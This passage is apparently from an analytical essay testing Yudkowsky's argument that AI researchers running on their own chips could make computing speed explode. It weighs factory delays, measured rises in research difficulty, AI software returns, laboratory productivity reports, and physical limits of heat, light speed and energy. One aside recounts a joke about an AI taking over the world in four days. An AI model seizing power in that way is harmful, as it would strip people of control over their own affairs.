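| none | 4.0 years | past infinity |
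| 1 day | 4.0 years | about 10^660 |
| 0.2 years | 5.6 years | about 4 billion |
| 6 months | 8.0 years | about 16,000 |
| 1 year | 12 years | 256 |
| 2 years (no time spent thinking) | 20 years | 32 |

If each doubling includes a fixed wait of a day, speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but little else changes, because the researchers would reach physical limits long before anyone noticed the difference. With a wait of a year, speed eventually doubles about once a year, the rate at which Moore first saw component counts growing. If manufacturing took four or five months, chip-making would fall between the 0.2-year and six-month rows, provided nothing went wrong and nobody needed a new process or factory.

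A 73-day wait also lasts about 205 subjective years for researchers running at 1,024 times human speed. The calculation assumes that they can't design the next generation until they have the current one. If they could, then at two subjective years per doubling they would design about a hundred further generations during one wait, and they could skip the rest and build only the last. Speed would then grow faster than any exponential. It still wouldn't reach infinity, because no design could take effect until 73 days after they finished it.

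Slow factories are enough to rule out infinite growth in a finite time, but they don't by themselves limit growth to an exponential. That limit holds only if the researchers also have to learn something from each generation of chips that they couldn't have worked out beforehand.

### Simulations, faster factories and software

Engineers already use simulation to avoid many experiments. Jed, a former Intel employee who had spent two years in process engineering, described how in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. The slowest chains of circuits limit a chip's speed. Engineers find them with physically realistic simulations, and the better the simulation, the closer they can safely go to that limit. But Jed also said that developing a manufacturing process takes a lot of physical experiment, much of which more computing power wouldn't speed up.

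A simulation has to include whatever physics matters, and people often find out what matters by making something and watching it fail. Suppose AIs could nonetheless predict every property of a new process without running a wafer. They could then skip generations, as above, but they would still have to wait for a factory to make the chips before they could run on them. Simulation alone therefore can't make computing speed become infinite in a finite time.

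AIs could also work on the factories. Yudkowsky pointed out that people have had little reason to build much faster instruments and robots while slow human brains would still limit progress. If researchers thought a thousand times as fast, slow equipment would become the bottleneck, and a sensible investor would spend money on speeding it up. He then raised an objection to his own argument, that new equipment takes a long time to build compared with rewriting a program, however great the demand.

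The total would be finite again only if the waits added up to a finite time, which they could do without halving each generation. If each wait were 10 per cent shorter than the last, starting from 0.2 years, the waits would add up to two years and the whole series would finish in 5.6 years. But the waits would have to keep shrinking indefinitely. The hundredth generation of chips would have to go from finished design to working computer in about three minutes, and later ones in less than a second. If the factories ever reached a shortest possible time, growth would become exponential again, though perhaps very fast.

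Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might avoid human factories. If it could work out the folded shapes of proteins by thought alone, he argued, it could probably design molecular machines soon afterwards. DeepMind's AlphaFold program, announced in 2020, predicts the shapes of most single proteins well, but nobody has since built that kind of molecular manufacturing. This is an imperfect test of his argument, because he imagined a superintelligence using the predictions, and AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Still, it suggests that a lot of work remains after protein shapes can be predicted.

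Yudkowsky joked in a footnote about an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait "twenty thousand subjective years" for its custom-ordered proteins. Such an AI would think nearly two million times as fast as a human, but how soon it finished would still depend mostly on how quickly the proteins were delivered.

The third way around the wait for new chips is to improve the software, because a better program can run immediately on existing chips. By 2013 Yudkowsky expected this. He no longer thought Moore's law would play much of a role, because an AI would sooner improve its algorithms or spread onto more of the world's computers than wait for "Intel-style factories". It would turn to new factories only if it had run out of other ways to improve. He acknowledged that an AI already using a large share of the available computers would have few left to spread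 onto. He guessed that such an AI would also have poor algorithms, and so more room to improve them, but said he was uncertain.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automated AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. Whether this happens depends largely on how quickly software gets harder to improve.

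Better software could plausibly speed researchers up a great deal without any factory. They would still have to wait while they tested new AI programs by running them, and a week-long test on the available computers would take a week until better methods shortened it. Software alone also can't produce endless doublings, because a fixed set of chips carries out a finite number of steps per second and every thought takes at least one step. After enough improvements, the researchers would need faster chips and would again have to wait for wafers to be made.

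### Why faster computers hadn't sped up progress

In the 1998 debate among Finney and colleagues about Vinge's Singularity, Hanson said that the enormous increase in computer speed during the twentieth century had not had much effect on the usual economic measures of progress, such as the growth rate of world output. We might expect to see some effect if processor speed matters. He added that progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though the processors doing the work, human brains, had stayed at the same speed.

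Hal Finney replied that there might still have been too little computing power to make a difference. Primitive simulation tools might contribute almost nothing until they pass some threshold. He wrote that if computing power kept growing, it would exceed the total power of human brains within a few decades. Problem-solving ability might then increase thousands or millions of times, if computers also had problem-solving methods as good as ours.

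Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered, it might double only every two years, and he doubted that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He also said people had always had many more ideas than they could carry out.

Amdahl's law suggests another explanation for Hanson's observation. Computers had sped up calculation, but not the people who decided what to calculate and interpreted the answers. If an engineer spends nine hours thinking for every hour she waits for a computer, a computer a thousand times as fast saves her less than an hour in ten. The weak effect of faster computers before 1998 therefore doesn't show that faster engineers would have a weak effect. But once the engineers speed up, the time taken by factories would limit progress in the same way, and Hanson's remark about ideas that nobody has carried out yet would matter much more.

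### Giving Intel the wrong computers

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's staff older or newer computers, to distinguish engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. He guessed that either change would shift the eighteen-month doubling time by about a month. If the engineers were themselves programs, however, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

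Jed thought the first guess was wrong. He estimated that the time needed to design a chip falls almost in proportion to the increase in computing power, so machines from ten years ahead could make a design cycle hundreds of times shorter. Design cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, which used up the extra power. Intel couldn't easily make up for slow processors by buying more, because software that divides work among many processors is hard to write and harder to change. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea how heavily Intel depended on physics simulations.

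The number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, which Jed conservatively assumed would gain nothing from the better computers. He therefore didn't conclude that Moore's law would run hundreds of times faster. He expected Intel to use the extra computing power for more radical designs.

His account weakens the case that unaided human thought produced the past doublings. It also fits Amdahl's law, with design as the part that speeds up and manufacturing as the part that doesn't. The account is better informed than Yudkowsky's guess, though it is one person's recollection and he warned that the question was hard to answer.

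*Sustained Strong Recursion* assumes that manufacturing does not hold back the engineers who run on their own chips. The factories' investors and customers are also software, and robotics supplies fast sensors and hands. Yudkowsky said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic", but he explained how to change it. If sensors and hands are the bottleneck, the equation should use the rate at which they improve with use instead of the improvement in chips.

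He also used the scenario to illustrate a setback. Suppose that, with human engineers, chip progress would have stalled from 2020 until a hard-won breakthrough in 2030. Researchers running 64 times as fast would get through those ten years in about two months. This holds if the ten years consist of thinking, or of experiments that speed up along with the researchers. If the time is spent waiting for ordinary equipment, it would still take ten years.

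### What the engineers' record measures

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2013 by describing a conversation with Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a graph showing Moore's law continuing at its usual pace past the point where a thousand-dollar computer is a billion times as powerful as a brain. Yudkowsky asked whether the usual pace made sense if minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil replied that those minds would be what kept the trend going.

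Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards. He countered Kurzweil's graph with his old doubling argument, starting with a doubling of eighteen months, which he called a "fully-as-naive extrapolation in the other direction". He didn't believe the numbers, but he believed Moore's law would run much faster with faster engineers.

Yudkowsky imagined minds a million times as fast as ours, which would get from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in under 21 hours. Probably no one would still expect them to need a year and a half for the next generation of chips. But his rule gives 47 seconds, and someone who believes in the 73-day wait can reject both figures.

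Yudkowsky supported his view with a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, but the relationship shifted when the US central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Lucas concluded that forecasters should look for causes that stay the same when conditions change. Yudkowsky treated the number of years per doubling as an observed pattern and the engineers' thinking as its cause. But "two years of thinking per doubling" is also a pattern observed under particular conditions, with existing factories, improving tools and growing staffs.

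A blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), repeats Sullivan's and Kitchen's objection about better tools and extends it to education and computer networks. The post therefore rejects a division into a human era followed by a machine era, and predicts that machines will gradually take over more of the work. The objection means that nobody has observed how long a doubling takes a fixed group of people with fixed tools, which is the figure Yudkowsky's argument depends on. It doesn't show that AI researchers would make slow progress.

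In the 1998 exchange with Finney and colleagues, Hanson had also made Kitchen's point about the growing number of researchers, though he asked whether anyone had the figures. He didn't expect that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time, or that having many more people work on computers in 1700 would have helped much.

Yudkowsky accepted that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips, but noted that computing power had grown faster than the investment. He also said Intel might have adjusted its research spending to keep to the pace the industry expected. If so, the smooth curve partly reflects the company's budgeting. A company that hires as many people as it needs to achieve a doubling every two years can stay on schedule for a long time even if the work is getting harder.

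This affects his main reply to people who expect rising difficulty to prevent an explosion. He argued that if difficulty rose smoothly and steeply enough to prevent one, human engineers would have achieved slower than exponential growth, but their growth was not that slow. His argument holds only if annual research stayed constant, and by his own account Intel's had grown exponentially.

Yudkowsky had a better argument for why faster researchers might speed up chip development even though more researchers hadn't. Intel was spending about 17 per cent of its sales on research, so it could have doubled its research staff, at some cost, but it hadn't done so to bring out chip generations twice as fast. He inferred that each discovery in chip-making has to build on the last, so faster researchers could reach the later ones sooner but extra researchers couldn't. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft,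 suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

Intel's engineers might equally have been waiting for trial wafers. In that case extra staff would have helped Intel little, as Yudkowsky says, but faster staff wouldn't have helped much either. The company's hiring is consistent with both explanations, but we might be able to tell which is right from its engineers' timesheets, if they recorded how long people spent waiting for the factory.

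## Whether each doubling takes more research than the last

Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling of speed takes two subjective years, however many doublings have already happened. Data on research spending across the industry can help test this assumption. Kitchen and Hanson both replied that the industry had kept adding researchers just to hold its pace. If they were right, each doubling had been taking more research than the last, and we need to know how much more.

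### How much harder is too hard

Let *b* measure how fast improvements get harder, so that each doubling takes 2^b times as much research as the one before. Yudkowsky assumed that *b* is 0, so every doubling takes the same amount of research. If *b* is 1, the amount doubles each time. Since his researchers think twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes 2^b/2, or 2^(b − 1), times as long as the last.

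| *b* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time taken, compared with the last doubling | Time taken by all the doublings, if the first takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0.50 | 4 years |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 0.57 | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 | 6.8 years |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 0.87 | 15 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 1.15 | infinite |

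The continuous version gives the same dividing line. Researchers running at speed *S* do *S* times as much research in a year as they did at the start, but each percentage point of improvement takes S^b times as much. The percentage growth rate of *S* is therefore proportional to S^(1 − b). If *b* is below 1, that rate rises with *S*, and speed reaches infinity at a finite date. If *b* is exactly 1, the extra speed offsets the extra difficulty and growth is exponential. If *b* is above 1, the percentage rate falls as *S* rises. Starting from a doubling time of two years, computers would be 1,024 times as fast after twenty years if *b* were 1, but only about 77 times as fast if it were 1.2.

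Chips getting harder to improve would defeat the finite-time argument only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the last.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known measurement in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's productivity. For chips, they compared the growth of transistor density, the number of transistors that fit in a given area, with the industry's research effort between 1971 and 2014. To measure that effort, they added up research spending by chip companies and equipment makers and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers. This gives a number of "effective" researchers, which differs from a headcount because the spending includes equipment.

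Density doubled about every two years throughout, while the number of effective researchers grew more than eighteenfold. Each researcher was therefore contributing about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in the other industries, products and firms they examined. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund used the same method and found a similar pattern outside the United States.

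To get *b* from these figures:

1. Forty-three years at two years each is about 21.5 doublings, so density grew about three-million-fold.
2. Research per doubling grew eighteenfold over the same period. Spread evenly, that is a rise of about 14 per cent at each doubling, since 1.14 multiplied by itself 21.5 times is about 18.
3. Since 2^b is 1.14, *b* is about 0.19.

If we put this rise into Yudkowsky's schedule, the first doubling takes two years, the second about 14 months, the third 8 months and the fourth 4.5 months. Each doubling takes about 0.57 times as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series takes about 4.7 years. An eighteenfold rise in the research needed for a doubling therefore delays the point at which computing speed becomes infinite by eight months.

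This happens because research effort grew only an estimated eighteen-fold over those 43 years. The researchers in the schedule get faster in step with the chips, so research effort would have had to grow about three-million-fold to cancel the gain. The estimate is open to dispute. Intel was three years old in 1971, for example, so counting Intel alone would give a much larger rise. But even if the true figure were twenty times higher, *b* would only be about 0.39.

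Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper uses slightly different figures, 25 doublings and 25 times as many researchers, which also give a *b* of about 0.19. It questions why the increase in researchers should be surprising, since going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million times adds vastly more transistors than the first doubling did, and there is no obvious reason to treat constant percentage growth as normal. That's a reasonable objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't affect the sum above, because Yudkowsky's premise is about doublings.

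### The help engineers got from their computers

The calculation has a weakness related to the objection Damien Sullivan and Kitchen made about design tools. Bloom and colleagues count computers by their cost, so a workstation bought in 2014 counts the same as a 1971 machine that cost as many years of skilled wages, even though the workstation could do far more. If better computers made each engineer more productive, the amount of useful research grew more than eighteenfold.

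That growth would not continue in Yudkowsky's scenario. In the past, computers got faster while the engineers using them didn't, so a simulation that once took a week came to take an hour. When the engineers run on the same computers, they speed up along with their simulations. A simulation that takes an hour of an engineer's time still takes an hour of her time on faster hardware, so the hardware no longer helps her get more done in each hour she experiences. Faster tools would then no longer hide the difficulty of the problem.

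The table shows how large this effect would have to be. The left-hand column gives the factor by which faster hardware raised one engineer's output between 1971 and 2014.

| Help from faster hardware | Total rise in research per doubling | *b* | Time taken by all the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 times | 0.19 | 4.7 years |
| 10 times | 180 times | 0.35 | 5.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 18,000 times | 0.66 | 9.5 years |
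| 165,000 times | 3 million times | 1 | infinite |

A factor of 165,000 seems absurd for all of an engineer's work, but it may be plausible for chip design alone. Jed, the former Intel employee, estimated that ten years of better computers brought a gain of hundreds of times, and four decades at that rate would far exceed 165,000. Computers help much less with manufacturing experiments, however. The factor for chip-making as a whole probably falls within the table's range, but nobody has measured it.

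### Density, headcount and the next twenty doublings

The 0.19 estimate of *b* is also based on density rather than speed. If processor speed had grown only as the square root of density, each doubling of speed would have needed two doublings of density, so *b* measured for speed would be twice as large, about 0.39. The continuous version would then reach infinity after 9.4 years, rather than about 3.6. If speed had grown less than eighteenfold while density grew three-million-fold, research effort would have grown faster than speed, and there would be no finite date.

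Yudkowsky's argument may benefit from assuming faster researchers rather than more of them. People in a large industry duplicate one another's work, so eighteen times as many researchers may have done much less than eighteen times as much useful research. If useful research grew only as the square root of the number of researchers, or about fourfold, *b* falls to 0.1 and the total to 4.3 years. A small team that thinks faster would avoid this duplication, though it would still have to wait for wafers to be made.

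Extending the trend indefinitely is harder to defend. We have an average over about twenty doublings, but the argument requires *b* to stay below 1 at every speed. On the 4.7-year schedule, the researchers would reach three million times human speed after another 21 or 22 doublings, with about a quarter of an hour left for all the later ones. There is no record of how hard those would be. Yudkowsky's conclusion that speed becomes infinite depends on those later doublings, though they aren't needed to justify worrying about machines that think a million times as fast as people.

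### Felten and the chess programs

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought that growth faster than exponential could be ruled out. In the CITP post that plots the strength of chess programs, he refers to his argument from the day before that the growth rate of machine intelligence won't literally become infinite, then turns to exponential growth as the obvious next hypothesis. But growth can be faster than exponential without its rate becoming infinite. Kurzweil's double exponential, for example, eventually overtakes any exponential, and its growth rate is finite at every date.

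Felten then doubted that growth would even be exponential. He found it very plausible that designing machines has the same kind of diminishing returns as chess, where exponentially better hardware and algorithms brought only steady gains in rating. If so, a machine's rate of improvement might be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, and intelligence at time *T* would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linear growth. He concluded that people who expect an explosion have to explain why machine design would be different.

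The chip record doesn't fit this version. In Felten's formula, designers whose ability stays the same add the same absolute amount every year. Chip designers in 2014 added about three million times as much density a year as those in 1971, but there were only about eighteen times as many of them by the economists' measure. Better tools would have to account for the entire remaining factor of 165,000.

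His idea about diminishing returns works better if it applies to percentage improvements. Suppose designers' output rises only with the logarithm of their speed, and each doubling also gets harder at the measured rate. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to (1 + log S)/S^0.19. It rises to about 2.3 times its original value when the researchers are about 64 times as fast as humans. It then falls, returning to about its original value by the time they reach a million times human speed. Speed never becomes infinite, but reaching a million times human speed would still be alarming.

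The formula that applies depends on whether we mean speed or quality. A chess program on a computer twice as fast gains only about 50 rating points if it takes the same time over each move, but it could also play the same moves in half the time. Yudkowsky's researchers likewise do the same work in less time, and the chess ratings don't count against that. Felten's evidence bears more directly on Good's intelligence explosion, since designing a better mind may well need more than extra time.

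### Returns to research in AI software

AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI, so people can look for the feedback in software as well as in chips. The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much computing to train. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

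Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the returns to this research much as one would for chips. If efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, which is 1/*b* in the notation above. They take both to be tripling every year, which gives a return of 1, so *b* is also 1, exactly on the dividing line.

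That result depends on two quite uncertain numbers, the growth of research effort and the rate of algorithmic progress. They cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories increased two- or threefold a year. The estimates they collect for algorithmic progress vary much more, as the table shows. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a model.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | *b* if research effort doubles every year | *b* if research effort triples every year |
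|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Pretraining, the figure the economists use | 3 times | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Whole training process, higher estimate | 10 times | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The values fall on both sides of 1, so it isn't yet clear whether AI software gets harder to improve too quickly for an explosion. Most of them are also well above the 0.19 for chips. This may be because software research really is getting harder sooner, or because rapid hiring in the last few years added more staff than could do useful work.

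More recent figures would probably raise *b*. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. They leave this growth out of their estimate because no laboratory publishes how its research budget divides between people, experiments and running AIs. Suppose a tenth of research spending went to running AIs whose numbers were growing at that pace, while everything else tripled every year. Total research effort would grow nearly sevenfold a year, and algorithmic efficiency would have to grow just as fast to keep *b* at 1.

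Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Forethought's 2025 paper, considers not only the returns but also how far software is from its effective limits and how much researchers lose by working in parallel. Effective limits would prevent growth to infinity even if *b* is below 1 today, because software that can only become a certain number of times more efficient can't keep doubling.

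### How much research a better AI adds

In Yudkowsky's argument, doubling the speed of the computers doubles the amount of research, because the computers are the researchers. The link is weaker at an AI laboratory, because people still do much of the work and experiments still use a lot of computing. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs more than a good return to research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states the general condition that a small improvement must add enough future research productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next one. On that account, the threshold isn't a particular level of intelligence, so reaching human equivalence would not by itself start the acceleration.

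Cunningham and colleagues try to put numbers on it. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines a model's results on many tests. The steps go like this:

1. Historically, doubling the effective computing behind a model adds about 4.5 points to its score.
2. If better algorithms count the same as more computing, doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds 4.5 points.
3. With a return to research of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research. To keep pace, the extra 4.5 points must double research productivity, which takes about 15 per cent per point.
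4. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic who used its Mythos Preview model reported working about four times as productively. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point.

At 9 per cent, doubling efficiency raises research by nearly half instead of doubling it. If nothing else increased, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, and the feedback would fade.

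The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. Other problems could mean the feedback is stronger. The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If all the improvement had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the rate over those nine points would have been at the threshold. The threshold also depends on the return to research. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, the threshold drops from 15 per cent to about 7, and 9 per cent is enough.

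Two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their assessment seems right. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which numbers would have to change.

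The loop could also be strong for a while and then fail. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if that one came to need no computing at all, the total would only halve. Some algorithms also have an obvious limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured larger training runs suggests another limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the computing available for training, and progress resumes only when someone adds more chips. Software research would then depend on the slow factories again. But they also mention the possibility that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept making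 the runs larger, and might have found different ones if the supply of chips had stopped growing.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code by hand in 2021 and used chatbots for short pieces from 2023. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited code themselves, sometimes whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about the report, Claude's share of the company's code rose from less than 5 per cent to 80 per cent. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

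Neither figure measures the speed of research. If writing code used to take a third of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long, the researcher works only about 1.4 times as fast. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own productivity gains at a similar level, between 1.4 and 2 times, while Anthropic's engineers estimated theirs at roughly four times.

The evidence on research judgement is more relevant to Yudkowsky's argument. When Anthropic compared people's decisions in AI research with Claude's, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging. So AIs can do some research tasks as well as a good human, but still need people to finish a project.

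The doublings of chip density didn't get closer together. They took about two years each until 2014, despite the extra researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe the past rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. Even if AI ability started doubling faster, the extra money and chips going into AI could explain it. The essay's argument requires the intervals to shrink because the researchers themselves are getting faster, and we can't separate that cause from the others using these figures.

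The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents accelerated sharply in 2026, according to an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in a September post (Willison, 2026). It was close to zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June. It stayed near that level into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the last jump came when staff got access to a new model, later released as GPT-6 Astra. The intervals between doublings shrank, but a company can double this figure by raising a budget or choosing a more expensive model, whether or not its research goes any faster.

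## Limits set by heat, distance and energy

Even if research never got harder, computing speed could keep doubling only until it reached a physical limit. Processor clock speeds reached such a limit within about ten years of the essay.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's transistors switch on and off in step with a clock, and each switch uses a little energy, which turns into heat. For decades engineers could speed up the clock without making chips hotter, because they were also shrinking the transistors. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rule relating transistor size to power in 1974. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes how this shrinking made circuits cheaper and faster and cut their power use.

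Suppose every length on a chip shrinks to 0.7 of its old value, and the supply voltage falls by the same factor. The National Academies find the heat from each square millimetre by multiplying four things:

1. The number of transistors doubles, because 1/0.7² is about 2.
2. Each transistor's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls to 0.7.
3. The clock runs 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast.
4. The energy of a switch also depends on the square of the voltage, which falls to 0.49.

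The product is 1, so the new chip has twice as many transistors, runs 43 per cent faster and gets no hotter.

Engineers raised clock frequency faster than the rule allowed. Intel's Shekhar Borkar found that it had doubled with every generation of two to three years, partly because designers did less work in each tick. Yudkowsky's claim that computing speed doubles every two years was therefore nearly true of the clock itself when he wrote it. Horowitz (2014) reports that in the 1990s frequency rose with about the square of the shrinkage, while voltage fell only with its square root. With those figures, the same product is 2 instead of 1, so the heat from each square millimetre was doubling with every generation.

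That couldn't last, and the voltage also became hard to reduce. A blog post, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), puts the difficulty at about one volt and says that significant current leaks through a transistor's insulating layer once the layer is less than seven atoms thick. A leaky transistor gives off heat even when it isn't switching.

The post dates the end of rising clock frequencies to 2007, though the rise had already slowed by then. Intel's fastest processors went from 200 MHz in 1996 to 3.8 GHz in late 2004, more than four doublings in eight years. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* reports that in 2002 people were predicting 30 GHz by 2010. By 2024 the fastest desktop processors reached a little over 6 GHz in short bursts. That is less than one doubling in twenty years, when a two-year doubling time would have given ten. Processors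 also do more per clock cycle than they used to, so a single chain of calculations has sped up by more than the clock has, but by far less than the thousandfold increase that ten doublings would give.

### More minds or a faster one

Transistors kept shrinking, and engineers used the extra ones to put more processors on each chip. Reducing heat was a good reason to do this. Two processors at half speed do as much work in total as one at full speed, and the slower processors can run at a lower voltage. Lowering the voltage from 1 to 0.8 cuts the energy used by each switch by 36 per cent.

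Extra processors let a laboratory run more AI researchers, but they speed up a single researcher only to the extent that its computation can run in parallel. Today's language models write one word or part of a word at a time, running many layers of calculation in order for each one. Extra processors can share the work within a layer, but each layer needs the result of the one before.

The neurons in a brain work in parallel, so adding processors would speed up an artificial brain up to a point. A single processor simulating 10^11 neurons has to update them one after another, and a second processor would halve the time. Once every neuron has its own processor, adding more no longer helps, and the speed depends on how quickly each processor can update its neuron and pass on the result.

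If a neuron's cycle lasts a thousandth of a second, a 4 GHz clock ticks four million times per cycle. If each update takes 1,000 ticks, including communication, an artificial brain can run at most 4,000 times as fast as a human one, a gain of about twelve doublings, and adding processors will not make it faster. This ceiling is rough. The 1,000 ticks are a guess, and an AI needn't imitate neurons at all, so the true ceiling could be well above or below this. A better program might also reach the same conclusion in fewer steps.

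### The schedule and the speed of light

Suppose engineers get around the heat problem and clock speeds start rising again. On Yudkowsky's schedule, the researchers must complete the *k*th doubling in 2/2^(k − 1) years. The table shows how far light travels in that time.

| Doubling | Time allowed | Distance light travels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 days | 37 billion km |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 36 million km |
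| 30 | 0.12 seconds | 35,000 km |
| 40 | 0.11 milliseconds | 34 km |
| 50 | 0.11 microseconds | 34 m |
| 59 | 0.22 nanoseconds | 6.6 cm |

Light takes 0.33 nanoseconds to cross 10 cm, which is longer than the 59th doubling would last. A signal therefore couldn't cross a 10 cm computer before the next generation was due. Halving the computer's width would postpone the problem by only one doubling, and even a computer as narrow as an atom would fail at the 89th.

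The schedule would fail much sooner, because the researchers have to do two years of thinking during each doubling, which takes far more than one signal. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the time a signal takes to cross a mind with the mind's cycle time. A human brain is about 10 cm across, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second, and its neurons cycle in about a millisecond, so a signal can cross the brain about once per cycle.

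Light is three million times as fast as a nerve signal. A computer the size of a brain could therefore run three million times as fast as a brain and still have time for a signal to cross it once per cycle. The researchers would pass that speed at the end of the 22nd doubling, half a minute before the four-year mark.

Sandberg also notes that the human mind acts as a whole only over hundreds of milliseconds. If one crossing per tenth of a second of human time is enough, the limit rises to 300 million times human speed and the schedule fails at the 30th doubling. He suggests that larger minds could work in levels, with small, fast parts doing most of the processing and slower parts coordinating them. This would help with any work that can be split into separate tasks, but researchers who had to fit a whole chip design together would still depend on the slow parts.

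### Heat in a small computer

The researchers could reduce the delays by making their computers smaller, but then the heat would have less surface to escape through. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information always produces some heat. Setting a bit to zero turns two possible states into one, which reduces the disorder inside the computer. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear somewhere else, and it appears as heat. At room temperature, erasing one bit produces at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat.

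Yudkowsky's figure for a human mind is 10^17 operations a second. If each operation erases one bit, a mind running at human speed would give off at least 0.3 milliwatts of heat, far less than the roughly 20 watts a brain uses. The next table applies this minimum to faster minds, each in a cube small enough for light to cross in one cycle.

| Speed compared with a human | Widest possible cube | Least heat | Heat through each square centimetre of surface |
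|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 300 m | 0.3 watts | almost none |
| 1 million times | 30 cm | 290 watts | 0.05 watts |
| 10 million times | 3 cm | 2,900 watts | 54 watts |
| 100 million times | 3 mm | 29,000 watts | 54,000 watts |

Cooling systems already remove tens of watts from each square centimetre of a processor, while the Sun's surface gives off about 6,300 watts per square centimetre. On these assumptions, nobody could cool a mind running much more than ten million times as fast as a human.

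This result doesn't depend much on the exact inputs, because the heat through each square centimetre rises with the cube of the speed. A mind ten times as fast performs ten times as many operations and has a hundredth of the surface, so that heat rises a thousandfold. If the brain's work needs only 10^14 operations a second, a later Moravec estimate cited in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the top speed is only ten times higher, rather than a thousand.

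Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, because you can work out what the bit was before. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps like this, so in principle it needn't produce any heat. In practice, errors occur and the computer has to erase them, which does produce heat. Sandberg adds that a mind taking in information from an unpredictable world can't always undo what it has recorded, and chip researchers would need a lot of experimental data. Reversible computers might well exceed ten million times human speed, but nobody knows by how much.

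### The most that a kilogram can compute

A computer that produced no heat would still need energy to work with. To carry out an operation, it has to move into a state that someone could tell apart from the previous one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least

h/4E

where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and *E* is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. A system running through a long series of different states needs twice as long for each one. Adding a joule of energy to a computer can therefore never gain it more than about 3 × 10^33 operations a second. The formula doesn't understate the time either, because Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that real states can get as close to the limit as you like.

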